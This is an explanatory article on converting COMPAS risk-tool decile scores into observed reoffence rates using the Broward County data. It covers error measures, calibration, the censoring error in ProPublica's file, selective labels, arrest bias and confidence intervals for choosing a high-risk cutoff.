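# Turning Risk-Tool Decile Scores into Reoffence Rates and Choosing the Cutoff for a High-Risk Label

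## Risk instruments, decile scores and the measures of error

A risk assessment instrument, in criminal justice, is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that ranks people by how likely they are to offend again. Judges consult the rankings when they decide whom to release before trial and, in some states, when they pass sentence. Probation and parole services use them to decide how closely to supervise people, and jails use them to decide where to house people. Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) trace the history of these instruments in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*. In the mid-twentieth century, officials relied on "best guess". They later used point scales whose weights professionals agreed among themselves, and only after that tools based on statistical calculation.

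An official usually receives a number from a risk tool, often from 1 to 10, or a word such as "high", neither of which is a probability. To learn how often people with a given score reoffend, someone has to follow them and count. Setting the cutoff for "high" requires a judgment about which mistakes are worse.

Much of the public argument about these instruments has concerned COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe (now Equivant) first developed in 1998. According to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a study of a New Mexico jail, hundreds of jurisdictions use the tool, which has 137 questions. The answers determine scores on about forty scales, most of which describe a person's needs, such as housing or treatment for drug use. The two main predictive scales cover general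 recidivism, meaning any new offence, and violent recidivism.

### From answers to a decile

The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, began using COMPAS in May 2008. Blomberg and colleagues report that about half of the information for a pretrial assessment came from official records, and that staff collected the rest in a scripted interview at the jail. The whole process took about twenty minutes. Mistakes in this information carry through to the score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* cites documented cases of people who received wrong scores because their criminal histories contained errors.

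The software then turns the answers into a raw score, which is a weighted sum. For the violence scale, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe's handbook for officials, gives the form of the sum, where each w is a weight:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Noncompliance means earlier failures under supervision. Northpointe has published which items enter each scale but, as Severson notes, keeps the weights secret. The two terms with minus signs, age and age at first arrest, can lower the score considerably. The handbook gives the example of a man of 51 with five past arrests for assault and other violent or weapons offences, enough to put him in the top tenth for history of violence. Because of his age, and because he was 33 at his first arrest, his predicted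 risk of violence is only 3 on the ten-point scale. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be 8.

Raw scores on the general recidivism scale run from −2.84 to 1.87 in Northpointe's reference data, and a score such as 0.3 is hard to interpret by itself. The company therefore compares each person with a norm group, a reference population whose scores set the decile boundaries. It ranks the norm group's raw scores from lowest to highest, divides the list into ten equal parts and records the raw score at each boundary. The composite norm group in the handbook has 7,381 members, sampled from prisons, jails, probation and parole. Its seventh part on this scale ends at 0.20 and its eighth at 0.40, so anyone with a raw score of 0.3 receives a decile score of 8. On some scales, tied scores make the groups unequal in size. For example, 30 percent of the norm group scored zero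 for noncompliance, and all of them fall in decile 1.

A decile score of 8 places a person above roughly 70 percent of the norm group and below roughly 20 percent of it. The same person can receive a different decile when compared with a different group. COMPAS offers eight norm groups (prison and parole, jail, probation, and a composite, each for men and for women), and the agency chooses which to use. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report from Wisconsin's corrections department, compared more than 21,000 of the state's own assessments with Northpointe's composite group in order to choose a better comparison group. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* warns that deciles are only relative, so a low decile for violence would not necessarily indicate low risk if the norm group happened to consist of very violent people.

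The last step is to label the deciles. On both recidivism scales, 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and a printout of results can group each person's bars under those three headings. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) justifies these labels by rank. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low because they are clearly below average, and scores of 8 and above may count as high "since they are in the top third of the distribution", though they are strictly the top three tenths. This reasoning includes no reoffence rate and would be the same if that group reoffended at 20 percent or at 90. The decile method doesn't determine the bands either, since Northpointe starts the top label on its substance abuse scale, "highly probable", at 5.

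A decile score of 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending. The ten parts of a norm group are equal in size, so if each decile's reoffence rate were ten times its number, the whole group's rate would be 55 percent, the average of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. The same would be true of every norm group, whether its members were in prison or on probation, whether they were followed for six months or five years, and whether the count covered all offences or only violent ones. But actual rates vary widely. In Broward County, about 45 percent of one sample reoffended in some way within two years, while 16 percent of another did so violently, according to the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods paper of a news investigation. An 8 for general recidivism and an 8 for violence can therefore hardly represent the same probability.

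### What the user still controls

An agency that buys a finished instrument cannot retrain it or change its weights, and with COMPAS it cannot even see them. It can still work out the reoffence rate for each decile score and choose the cutoff for a high-risk label.

A rate table gives the share of people at each score who had a recorded reoffence. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) builds one for Broward County, replacing each decile with the observed rate among all the black and white defendants who received it. Building the table takes the scores, the later records and some counting, and can be done without knowing how the instrument works.

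The agency can also choose the cutoff, the lowest score or probability that earns the high-risk label. Northpointe's bands are a default, and Severson notes that jurisdictions depart from them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, calls the choice "not an innocuous question" and asks whether high risk should start at 20, 35 or 45 percent, and whether violent crime should have a lower cutoff than other crime. Lowering the cutoff applies the high-risk label to more of the people who will reoffend, but also to more of those who will not. The agency can use statistics to measure this trade-off, but not to decide whether to accept it.

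### The Broward County data

Outsiders can study these scores because of a dispute that began in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people whom the Broward sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opened with two arrests for petty theft. A black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8 and faced no new charge in two years; a white man of 41 with armed robbery convictions scored 3 and later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse. Overall, the article reported that black defendants who did not reoffend received a higher-risk label almost twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe rejected the analysis and argued that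 a label should be judged by how often it is right, a measure on which the two groups were close. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, outside researchers, also criticised ProPublica's statistics. The two sides were largely dividing the same counts by different totals. The files stayed public and researchers still use them, as *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* did in October 2026, even though *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year file holds over 40 percent more reoffenders than it should, which inflates the overall reoffence rate.

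### One table, seven measures

To count errors, ProPublica kept the 7,214 defendants with enough follow-up and checked which of them had a recorded reoffence, meaning a new criminal charge, within two years. A charge is not the same as a crime, since many crimes never lead to one. ProPublica treated every score of 5 or more as high risk, so the label covers Northpointe's medium band as well as its high one. It based this choice on a remark in Northpointe's handbook that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. *Predicting Crime*, a chapter of the textbook *Elements of Data Science* that reproduces the counts from the public file, calls the choice arbitrary, which seems fair. With that cutoff, the defendants fall into four cells, according to whether they were labelled high risk and whether they had a recorded reoffence.

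| | High risk (5–10) | Not high risk (1–4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 2,035 (true positives) | 1,216 (false negatives) | 3,251 |
| Did not reoffend | 1,282 (false positives) | 2,681 (true negatives) | 3,963 |
| Total | 3,317 | 3,897 | 7,214 |

"Positive", a term from medical testing, refers to the high-risk label, so a false positive is a person who was labelled high-risk but did not reoffend. Each of the usual measures is one number in the table divided by another, except the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of two such results.

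| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of everyone who reoffended | 3,251 / 7,214 | 45.1% |
| Selection rate | Share of everyone with the high-risk label | 3,317 / 7,214 | 46.0% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Among people who did not reoffend, share with the label | 1,282 / 3,963 | 32.3% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Among people who reoffended, share without the label | 1,216 / 3,251 | 37.4% |
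| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Among people with the label, share who reoffended | 2,035 / 3,317 | 61.4% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | Among people without the label, share who reoffended | 1,216 / 3,897 | 31.2% |
| Likelihood ratio (LR) | How many times more often the label falls on reoffenders than on others | (2,035 / 3,251) / (1,282 / 3,963) | 1.94 |

The FPR and FNR divide by the row totals, so they give the error rates among people who did not reoffend and people who did. The PPV and FOR divide by the column totals, so they give the reoffence rates among people who were labelled high risk and people who were not. A judge knows a defendant's label but not whether he will reoffend, so the PPV is closer to what the judge needs to know. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about the FPR, which is the chance that someone like him is labelled high risk anyway.

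The 1,282 false positives are 32.3 percent of the people who did not reoffend and 38.6 percent of the people labelled high-risk. Elements of Data Science points out that "false positive rate" could as easily have meant the second figure, and that it refers to the first only by convention.

The best-known number from the investigation is also easy to misread. ProPublica wrote that the score correctly predicted reoffending 61 percent of the time. That is the PPV, which covers only the defendants labelled high risk. Across all 7,214 defendants, the label was correct for (2,035 + 2,681) / 7,214, or 65.4 percent. Even this figure slightly overstates how useful the label is, because calling nobody high risk would have been correct for 54.9 percent of them.

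The likelihood ratio is easiest to understand in terms of odds. Before considering the label, the odds that a defendant will reoffend are 3,251 to 3,963, or 0.82 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 1.94 gives 1.59 to 1 for a defendant with the label, which is equivalent to the PPV of 61.4 percent. A label with a likelihood ratio of 1 would be worthless because it would leave the odds unchanged.

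These counts can also be used to check the "8 means 80 percent" reading directly. Elements of Data Science gives the number of defendants at each decile, and with those numbers the reading implies an average reoffence rate of 72 percent for defendants scoring 5 and above and 22 percent for those scoring lower. The actual rates were 61 and 31 percent. Broward's defendants were also not evenly distributed over the scale as a norm group is, since 1,440 of them scored 1 and only 383 scored 10.

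The AUC (area under the curve) is the share of all pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender in which the reoffender has the higher score, counting a tie as half. Broward has almost 12.9 million such pairs. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1. The AUC depends on each person's own score, so it cannot be calculated from the two-by-two table, which groups a score of 5 with a score of 10. ProPublica calculated a related measure, a concordance that also takes account of how soon people reoffended. It was 63.6 percent with the three bands and 66.4 percent with the ten deciles, so merging scores into bands lost some of the ordering.

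Northpointe's handbook lists AUCs for COMPAS between 0.65 and 0.74 from studies in Michigan, New York and California. A systematic review of six pretrial instruments, which *Man and machine* cites, found a similar range, from 0.64 to 0.73. At an AUC of 0.70, an instrument ranks the non-reoffender as the higher risk in three of every ten pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender.

### Calibration and ranking

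The AUC measures ranking, that is, whether people who reoffend tend to score higher than people who do not. It does not measure calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities match the observed rates. If a rate table is well calibrated, about 40 in 100 of the people it gives a 40 percent chance of reoffending will reoffend. Calibration applies to a decile score only once someone attaches a reoffence rate to it, because a decile alone gives no probability.

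Calibration and discrimination can each fail without the other. Halving every entry in an accurate rate table leaves the ranking of people and the AUC unchanged, but makes every probability half what it should be. If all 7,214 Broward defendants were given the same 45.1 percent probability, the figure would be correct for the group as a whole, but every pair would be tied, the AUC would drop to 0.5, and nobody could use the result to decide whom to release.

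Correcting a score's probabilities does not improve its ranking of people. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) explains why, though the reason has long been known in signal detection theory. The standard ways of recalibrating a score stretch or squeeze the scale but never put a lower-scoring person above a higher-scoring one. If the new scale also keeps different scores distinct, every old cutoff has a matching new one that picks out the same people, so the FPR, the FNR and the likelihood ratio stay the same. Suppose an agency believed that half of the people at decile 5 reoffend, then learns from its own records that the share is 40 percent. If it corrects the rate table but leaves the cutoff at 5, the label still applies to the same defendants, and the same number of them are false positives. The correction can make a difference only if the agency moves the cutoff in response to the new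 rate.

*Man and machine* reports that very few validation studies include any measure of calibration. Agencies need that information to choose a cutoff, because the AUC measures how well an instrument ranks people by risk, not how many of those who score an 8 go on to reoffend.

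## Choosing the outcome and building the sample

Before calculating the reoffence rate for people who score an 8, an analyst has to decide what counts as reoffending, how long to track people and whom to include. In Broward County, one mistake about whom to include raised the calculated overall reoffence rate from 36 to 45 percent, and nobody seems to have pointed it out for three years.

### The event, the clock and time in custody

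*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes criminal justice as a funnel. Police learn of only some crimes and make arrests for only some of those, and fewer still end in a charge or a conviction. An analyst can count reoffences at any of these stages. Counting arrests misses the fewest offences but includes some people who committed none. Counting convictions excludes most of those people, but it misses more real offences, and convictions take longer to appear in the records.

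ProPublica started from a definition Northpointe used in 2009, "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing". It took this to mean a criminal offence that led to a jail booking and came after the crime for which the person was in jail when scored. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations and arrests for missing a court date. It also left out later charges for crimes that predated the assessment, since these result from slow police work and not a new offence. For violent reoffending it used the FBI's list of murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault, so a simple assault counts as general reoffending but not as violent reoffending.

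The outcome to count depends on the decision. A judge concerned about danger to the public needs the rate of violent reoffending, while one concerned that a defendant will miss court needs the rate of missed court dates, which ProPublica excluded and COMPAS predicts on a separate scale. For any outcome, the sample must include the people who did not have it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* points out that one of ProPublica's public files on violent reoffending drops everyone whose new offence was non-violent. This makes the violent reoffending rate too high, because these people should be counted as not having reoffended violently.

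ProPublica followed people for two years because that is the period given in Northpointe's handbook and a federal study of 25,000 prisoners had found that most of those who reoffend do so within two years of release. A longer window can only raise the rate, so one-year and two-year tables are not comparable.

Follow-up began on the day of the assessment, usually within a day of the person's arrival in jail. Someone who then spends six months in jail has little chance to offend in the community, so counting those months as time without an offence would make him look safer than he is. ProPublica therefore subtracted time in jail or prison for the original offence, and required two years of freedom from anyone it counted as a non-reoffender. It did not treat reoffenders the same way, and a few of them, less than 2 percent, committed the new offence while still in custody. Removing them would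 lower the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

Errors and gaps in the records can also distort reoffence rates. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that it had matched 3.75 percent of the scores to the wrong court files. The criminal records came from the county clerk, so a person who died, or who moved to Georgia and committed a burglary there, might appear as a non-reoffender.

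### The reoffenders who should not have been there

ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody the sheriff's office assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two years of follow-up. Statisticians call it censoring when observation stops before the follow-up window closes. ProPublica kept people who had two full years of follow-up *or* a recorded reoffence within two years. If two people were assessed on the same day in September 2014 and only one reoffended that December, the person who reoffended would stay in the file and the one with no new offence would drop out.

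The economist Matias Barenstein discovered the mistake by plotting the number of people in the file by assessment date. The file includes 998 reoffenders assessed after 1 April 2014 but no non-reoffenders assessed after that date. Removing those 998 people reduces the number of reoffenders from 3,251 to 2,253 and leaves the number of non-reoffenders at 3,963. The file then has 6,216 people, and the two-year reoffence rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

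The table below illustrates this error with an invented example of 200 people, half of whom have the high-risk label. The second column has 50 percent more reoffenders than the first and the same number of non-reoffenders.

| | Invented, correct | Invented, extra reoffenders | Broward, corrected | Broward, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk: reoffended / did not | 60 / 40 | 90 / 40 | 1,412 / 1,282 | 2,035 / 1,282 |
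| Not high risk: reoffended / did not | 20 / 80 | 30 / 80 | 841 / 2,681 | 1,216 / 2,681 |
| Base rate | 40% | 50% | 36.2% | 45.1% |
| PPV | 60% | 69% | 52.4% | 61.4% |
| FOR | 20% | 27% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| FPR | 33% | 33% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| FNR | 25% | 25% | 37.3% | 37.4% |

The PPV and the FOR are both calculated from groups that include reoffenders and non-reoffenders, so adding only reoffenders raises both. It also raises the reoffence rate at every score, and Barenstein finds the published rate too high at all ten deciles. The FPR stays the same because the mistake did not affect the non-reoffenders, and the FNR changes only if the extra reoffenders' scores differ from those of the other reoffenders. In Broward they hardly differed, with 62 percent of the extra reoffenders scoring 5 or more, compared with 63 percent of the other reoffenders.

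ProPublica's best-known finding, the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants, therefore remains after the correction. But the PPV, the share of defendants with a score of 5 or more who reoffended, falls from 63 to 55 percent for black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants. The label is correct for 65.8 percent of all defendants in the corrected file, while labelling nobody high risk would be correct for 63.8 percent.

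Because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the other reoffenders, a reader can roughly correct a published Broward rate without the original file. The mistake multiplied the odds of reoffending at each score by about 3,251 / 2,253, or 1.44. A published rate of 61.4 percent corresponds to odds of 1.59 to 1. Dividing those odds by 1.44 gives 1.10 to 1, or a rate of 52.4 percent, which matches the corrected PPV.

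The simplest way to avoid the problem is to use one assessment cutoff date for everybody. The date should arguably be earlier than April 2014, because people who spend time in custody need longer to accumulate two years of freedom, but moving it to mid-January changes the rate only to 36.3 percent. The alternative is a survival estimate, which includes people for as long as the records cover them. It calculates the share of people still under observation who reoffend at each point in time, then combines these shares into a two-year figure. For the 10,331 people in ProPublica's fuller file, this gives 34.2 percent. The method assumes that people whose follow-up ends early are like those whose follow-up continues.

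### People whom judges did not release

Changing the date does not help with a defendant who stays in jail until trial. *Selective labels* is the usual term for data in which past decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a detained person cannot fail to appear in court and has very little opportunity to commit a crime. Recording detained defendants as non-reoffenders would wrongly attribute the effect of detention to the defendants themselves, but leaving them out means that the table describes only the kind of people judges release.

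The second option can still mislead. A judge hears things at a bail hearing that the score does not include. If judges detain the more dangerous of the people who score 8, the reoffence rate among those released will understate the rate for everyone who scores 8. An analyst can fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score and record, but the judge may have had reason to doubt that. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in these outcomes rests on assumptions nobody can verify.

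Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use a weaker assumption. In New York City, which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place, and some judges release far more people than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 27 percent of those released miss court or face a new arrest when judges release 70 percent of defendants, 29 percent when they release 80 percent, and 31 percent when they release 90 percent. Since the judges see similar defendants, the difference comes from whom they release, and extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone gives a rate of 33 percent for all defendants.

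The real data covered arraignments from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 72 percent of defendants, and 30 percent of those later missed court or faced a new arrest. Correcting for selection in this way reduced a prediction model's mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, by about 12.5 percent. It barely changed the racial disparity in the model's scores, which needed a separate adjustment. No judge releases everyone, so the estimate depends on the shape of the line beyond the most lenient judges. The method also requires that judges affect misconduct only through the release decision. A large city court can try it, but a county with three judges and a few hundred cases at each score probably can't. Such a county should at least publish how many people at each score it never released.

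### Supervision that changes the outcome

A high score can also prompt officials to intervene in ways that reduce reoffending. Suppose 60 percent of people with a score of 9 would reoffend under ordinary supervision, but a probation service gives all of them weekly meetings and drug treatment, which lowers the rate to 40 percent. The rate table will then show 40 percent. If an official concludes from this that a 9 is not so risky and stops the treatment, the rate will rise to 60 percent.

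*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) examines this in child welfare, where staff decide which cases to investigate. A model trained on outcomes as they happened rated some cases that needed investigation as low risk. The remedy was to predict the outcome that would follow without an investigation, and to evaluate the model against that outcome. The evidence is from another field, but a probation service that acts on its own scores faces the same problem.

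The corresponding figure for a rate table is the reoffence rate at each score under one stated kind of supervision. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) gives a formula that estimates this rate by weighting each person who received that supervision by 1/p, where p is the probability that someone with the same characteristics and score would receive it.

Suppose 200 people have the same score and half of them have long criminal records. The service gives ordinary supervision to 20 of the 100 with long records and 80 of the 100 with short ones. If 12 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 reoffend, the raw rate under ordinary supervision is 36 percent. But people with long records make up only 20 percent of those under ordinary supervision, compared with half of everyone with that score. Weighting corrects for this and gives 12 / 0.2 + 24 / 0.8 = 90 out of 200, or 45 percent.

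The calculation works only if the file includes everything that influenced both the choice of supervision and the chance of reoffending, and if some people of every kind received ordinary supervision. If policy sends everyone who scores 9 to intensive supervision, there is nobody with that score to weight, and the data cannot be used to estimate their reoffence rate under ordinary supervision.

The distortion can also be upward, because officers who meet someone every week may notice offences they would otherwise have missed. Detention can change later conduct too. Barenstein cites research by Bo Cowgill, who used the Broward data and found that judges sometimes follow COMPAS scores when they set bail. He also found that the longer detention this can cause affects whether defendants reoffend.

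### Arrests as a measure of offending

All of these rates count what the police recorded. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) explain why this matters even for people with identical records. If two people each have three past arrests and one lives where police patrol heavily, he has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to arrest. For the same reason, he is more likely to be arrested again for the same conduct. A tool can therefore predict his rearrest correctly but overstate how much he offends.

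*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) observes that developers often call a tool objective because it gives the same prediction for two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record, which assumes that the arrest records are comparable. Checking the tool against arrests will not test that assumption.

Zilka and colleagues tried to measure the problem. They used court records from Harris County, Texas, to calculate scores on four scales in current use, leaving out COMPAS because its formula is secret. They then compared black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest histories. Black people scored higher by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each scale's range. The researchers next estimated the crimes that had not led to arrest. They worked out how often each offence leads to arrest from national surveys in which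 people report their own drug offences and drunk driving, and victims report thefts and assaults. If a group has 100 arrests for an offence that leads to arrest 5 percent of the time, it committed about 2,000 such offences. The researchers spread the hidden offences over the people in the court records and matched them again, this time on estimated crimes. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 percent of each scale's range.

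That is a large change, but much of it depends on simulation. Nobody knows who committed the hidden crimes, so the researchers assigned them at random within each demographic group, giving more weight to people with more arrests. They also applied national arrest rates to a single Texas county. The black–white result persisted when they varied these assumptions, but the results for Hispanic people were unstable and showed no similar increase. The study is good evidence that a comparison based on arrests can hide a bias, but weaker evidence of its exact size.

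The case for using arrests as the outcome is strongest for violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) summarise it in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. Victims' descriptions of violent offenders give roughly the same racial mix as arrest records, and police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for robbery than for drug possession. The paper also analyses almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported between 2007 and 2016. An arrest followed 56 percent of the incidents with a white offender and 42 percent of those with a black offender. The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62 against 44 percent) and robbery (36 against 19 percent), and small for murder and rape.

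Much of this difference reflects where the offences happened. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89 percent of the offenders were black. In Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest and 57 percent of the offenders were black. Within each city, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. If violent rearrests followed the same pattern, a rate table built from them would understate offending by black people relative to white people, whereas the usual concern is that it would overstate it.

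The researchers nevertheless doubt that violent arrests are a reliable measure. Only about 29 percent of reported rapes led to an arrest, compared with 73 percent of murders, so a table based on arrests will badly understate reoffending among sex offenders, whatever their race. The data also leave out unreported crimes.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) go further in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They write that they know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and that reliable figures exist only for arrests. This seems too strong for violent crime, since victims' reports do not depend on whether the police arrested anyone. Their claim is much better supported for drug crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white people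 are at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, although black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. ProPublica's general recidivism measure combines violent offences, drug offences and everything else that leads to a jail booking, so the net direction of its bias is hard to know.

An analyst who doesn't know the true number of hidden offences can still calculate how many it would take to overturn a result. That 2020 paper does so for the finding that black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffend at similar rates. Twenty undetected white reoffenders, all at decile 8, would be enough for the standard statistical test to reject that finding. In data from Pennsylvania, the test rejected equal rates at the outset, because white offenders were less likely to be rearrested than black offenders with the same score. It would no longer do so if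 6.9 percent of the white reoffenders had escaped detection. These are worst cases, since they assume the hidden offenders have the scores that affect the result most, but an analyst can't rule them out from the records.

The paper also gives limits for the error measures, on the simplifying assumption that every recorded reoffence is genuine. Suppose that 5 percent of the 2,454 white defendants in ProPublica's published file, or 123 people, reoffended without detection. The PPV for white defendants could then range from 59 percent, if none of the 123 had the high-risk label, to 74 percent, if all of them did. The FNR could range from 42 to 54 percent. An agency can narrow such ranges by counting violent offences separately, where the evidence of racial bias in arrests is weaker, but it will then have fewer reoffences at each score.

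### What a published rate table must state

- The event: arrest, charge or conviction, for which offences, and with which exclusions.
- The records searched, the area they cover and the estimated rate of wrong matches.
- The length of follow-up, the day the clock starts and the treatment of time in custody.
- The range of assessment dates, and confirmation that the same date limit applies to reoffenders and non-reoffenders.
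- The number of people at each score, the number the analyst left out, and why.
- How many people at each score never left custody, and any method used to estimate their outcomes.
- The supervision or treatment that people at each score received.
- The violent rate next to the general one, and how far undetected offences could move each of them.

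## Turning each score into a reoffence rate by counting

Once the outcome and the sample are settled, the calculation itself is short. An analyst sorts people by decile score and, for each score, divides the number who had a recorded reoffence by the number who received that score:

rate at decile d = people at decile d who reoffended / all people at decile d

The reoffence rate among people with a given score becomes the probability for everyone who receives that score in future. If 40 of the 100 people who scored 6 reoffended, anyone who later scores 6 is given a 40 percent probability of reoffending. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* builds its Broward table this way and ignores race, which is reasonable only if each score corresponds to roughly the same reoffence rate in each racial group. *Algorithmic Fairness*, a companion chapter to the textbook's Predicting Crime, calculates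 the rates with one short function that groups the defendants by decile and averages a column of ones and zeros recording whether each person reoffended.

### Recovering the Broward counts

Someone without the original file can often work out the counts for each decile from published error rates. Raising the cutoff by one score removes the high-risk label only from people at one decile, so the difference between two neighbouring cutoffs gives the counts for that decile.

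*Algorithmic Fairness* gives the error rates for all 7,214 defendants at the lowest cutoffs. With a cutoff of 2, only the 1,440 people at decile 1 are not labelled high-risk, and 21.4 percent of them, or 308, reoffended within two years. With a cutoff of 3, the 2,381 people at deciles 1 and 2 are not labelled high-risk, and 601 of them reoffended. Subtracting the decile 1 figures leaves 293 reoffenders among the 941 people at decile 2, or 31.1 percent. The same method gives 281 of 747 at decile 3 and 334 of 769 at decile 4, give or take one person because the published rates are rounded. These four deciles contain 1,216 reoffenders and the six above them contain 2,035, for a total of 3,251 in the file.

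The printed rates stop at a cutoff of 5, but *COMPAS Analysis II*, an online tutorial, gives the false positive rate and the share of reoffenders labelled high-risk at all ten cutoffs. It covers only the 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants in the file, and it counts any reoffence before the records end. That adds 194 people to the 2,867 in these two groups who reoffended within two years. Converting the rates to numbers of people, subtracting the numbers at neighbouring cutoffs and adding the two groups gives exact counts of reoffenders and non-reoffenders at each score.

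| Decile | Black and white defendants | Reoffended at any time | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,079 | 254 | 23.5% | 21.1–26.2% |
| 2 | 754 | 261 | 34.6% | 31.3–38.1% |
| 3 | 619 | 263 | 42.5% | 38.7–46.4% |
| 4 | 670 | 315 | 47.0% | 43.3–50.8% |
| 5 | 606 | 306 | 50.5% | 46.5–54.5% |
| 6 | 578 | 343 | 59.3% | 55.3–63.3% |
| 7 | 543 | 347 | 63.9% | 59.8–67.8% |
| 8 | 473 | 346 | 73.2% | 69.0–76.9% |
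| 9 | 478 | 347 | 72.6% | 68.4–76.4% |
| 10 | 350 | 279 | 79.7% | 75.2–83.6% |
| All | 6,150 | 3,061 | 49.8% | 48.5–51.0% |

The reoffence rate in *COMPAS Analysis II* rises from 24 percent at decile 1 to 80 percent at decile 10, an average of about 6 percentage points per decile, although the paper describes the rise as about 10 percent with each decile. The rate rises by 11 points from decile 1 to decile 2, but by only 3.5 from decile 4, the top of Northpointe's low band, to decile 5, the bottom of its medium band.

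The rates at deciles 5 and 6 happen to be close to 50 and 60 percent, but that match disappears when the follow-up period changes.

### How far chance could move each rate

A rate counted from a limited number of people is an estimate. Another 606 defendants with the same true risk as those at decile 5 would hardly produce exactly 306 reoffenders again. The last column of the table gives a range for each rate, using a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For x reoffenders among n people, the 95 percent interval is the centre plus or minus the margin:

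centre = (x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

margin = 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

If analysts repeated a study many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Suppose a small county finds that 25 of the 50 people who scored 7 reoffended. The centre of the interval is 26.92 / 53.84, or 50 percent. The margin is 1.96 × √13.46 / 53.84, or 13.4 points, so the interval runs from roughly 37 to 63 percent. The county knows little more than that people who score 7 are neither very safe nor nearly certain to reoffend.

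Many textbooks give a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which produces almost the same answer in this case. It fails for bands with few people and for rates near 0 or 100 percent. If none of 10 people reoffended, it gives an interval from 0 to 0 percent, with no uncertainty, whereas Wilson's formula gives 0 to 28 percent.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many people. Near a rate of 50 percent, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 96 people with the same score, and a margin of 5 requires about 385. Only decile 10 in the Broward table has fewer than 385 people.

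Even with these numbers, some neighbouring deciles are hard to tell apart. The 3.5-point difference between deciles 4 and 5 has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the true rates might be equal. An agency that starts its high-risk label at decile 5 therefore separates two groups whose recorded reoffence rates differed very little.

The intervals account only for random sampling variation. They assume that the counts are correct and that the cases are independent, which is false if the same person appears several times. A large sample narrows the interval but does not correct errors in the counts. For example, the published two-year rate has an interval from about 44 to 46 percent, while the corrected rate in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* is 36.2 percent.

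### Scores with too few people

A county that scores 300 people a year will have about 30 at each decile, and perhaps 10 at some of them. The easiest way to narrow the intervals is to merge neighbouring deciles. If 25 of 50 people reoffended at decile 7 and 30 of 50 at decile 8, then 55 of 100 reoffended in the merged band, and the interval narrows to 45–64 percent.

The drawback of merging scores is that everyone in the merged band gets the same rate, and the agency can no longer put a cutoff within the band. Northpointe's low band merges too many scores for this purpose. Its members in Broward had a two-year reoffence rate of 31 percent, but the rate was 21 percent at decile 1 and 43 percent at decile 4. An analyst should decide which scores to merge based on the number of people at each, before looking at the reoffence rates. Merging scores because their rates happen to look alike makes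 the table seem more precise than it is.

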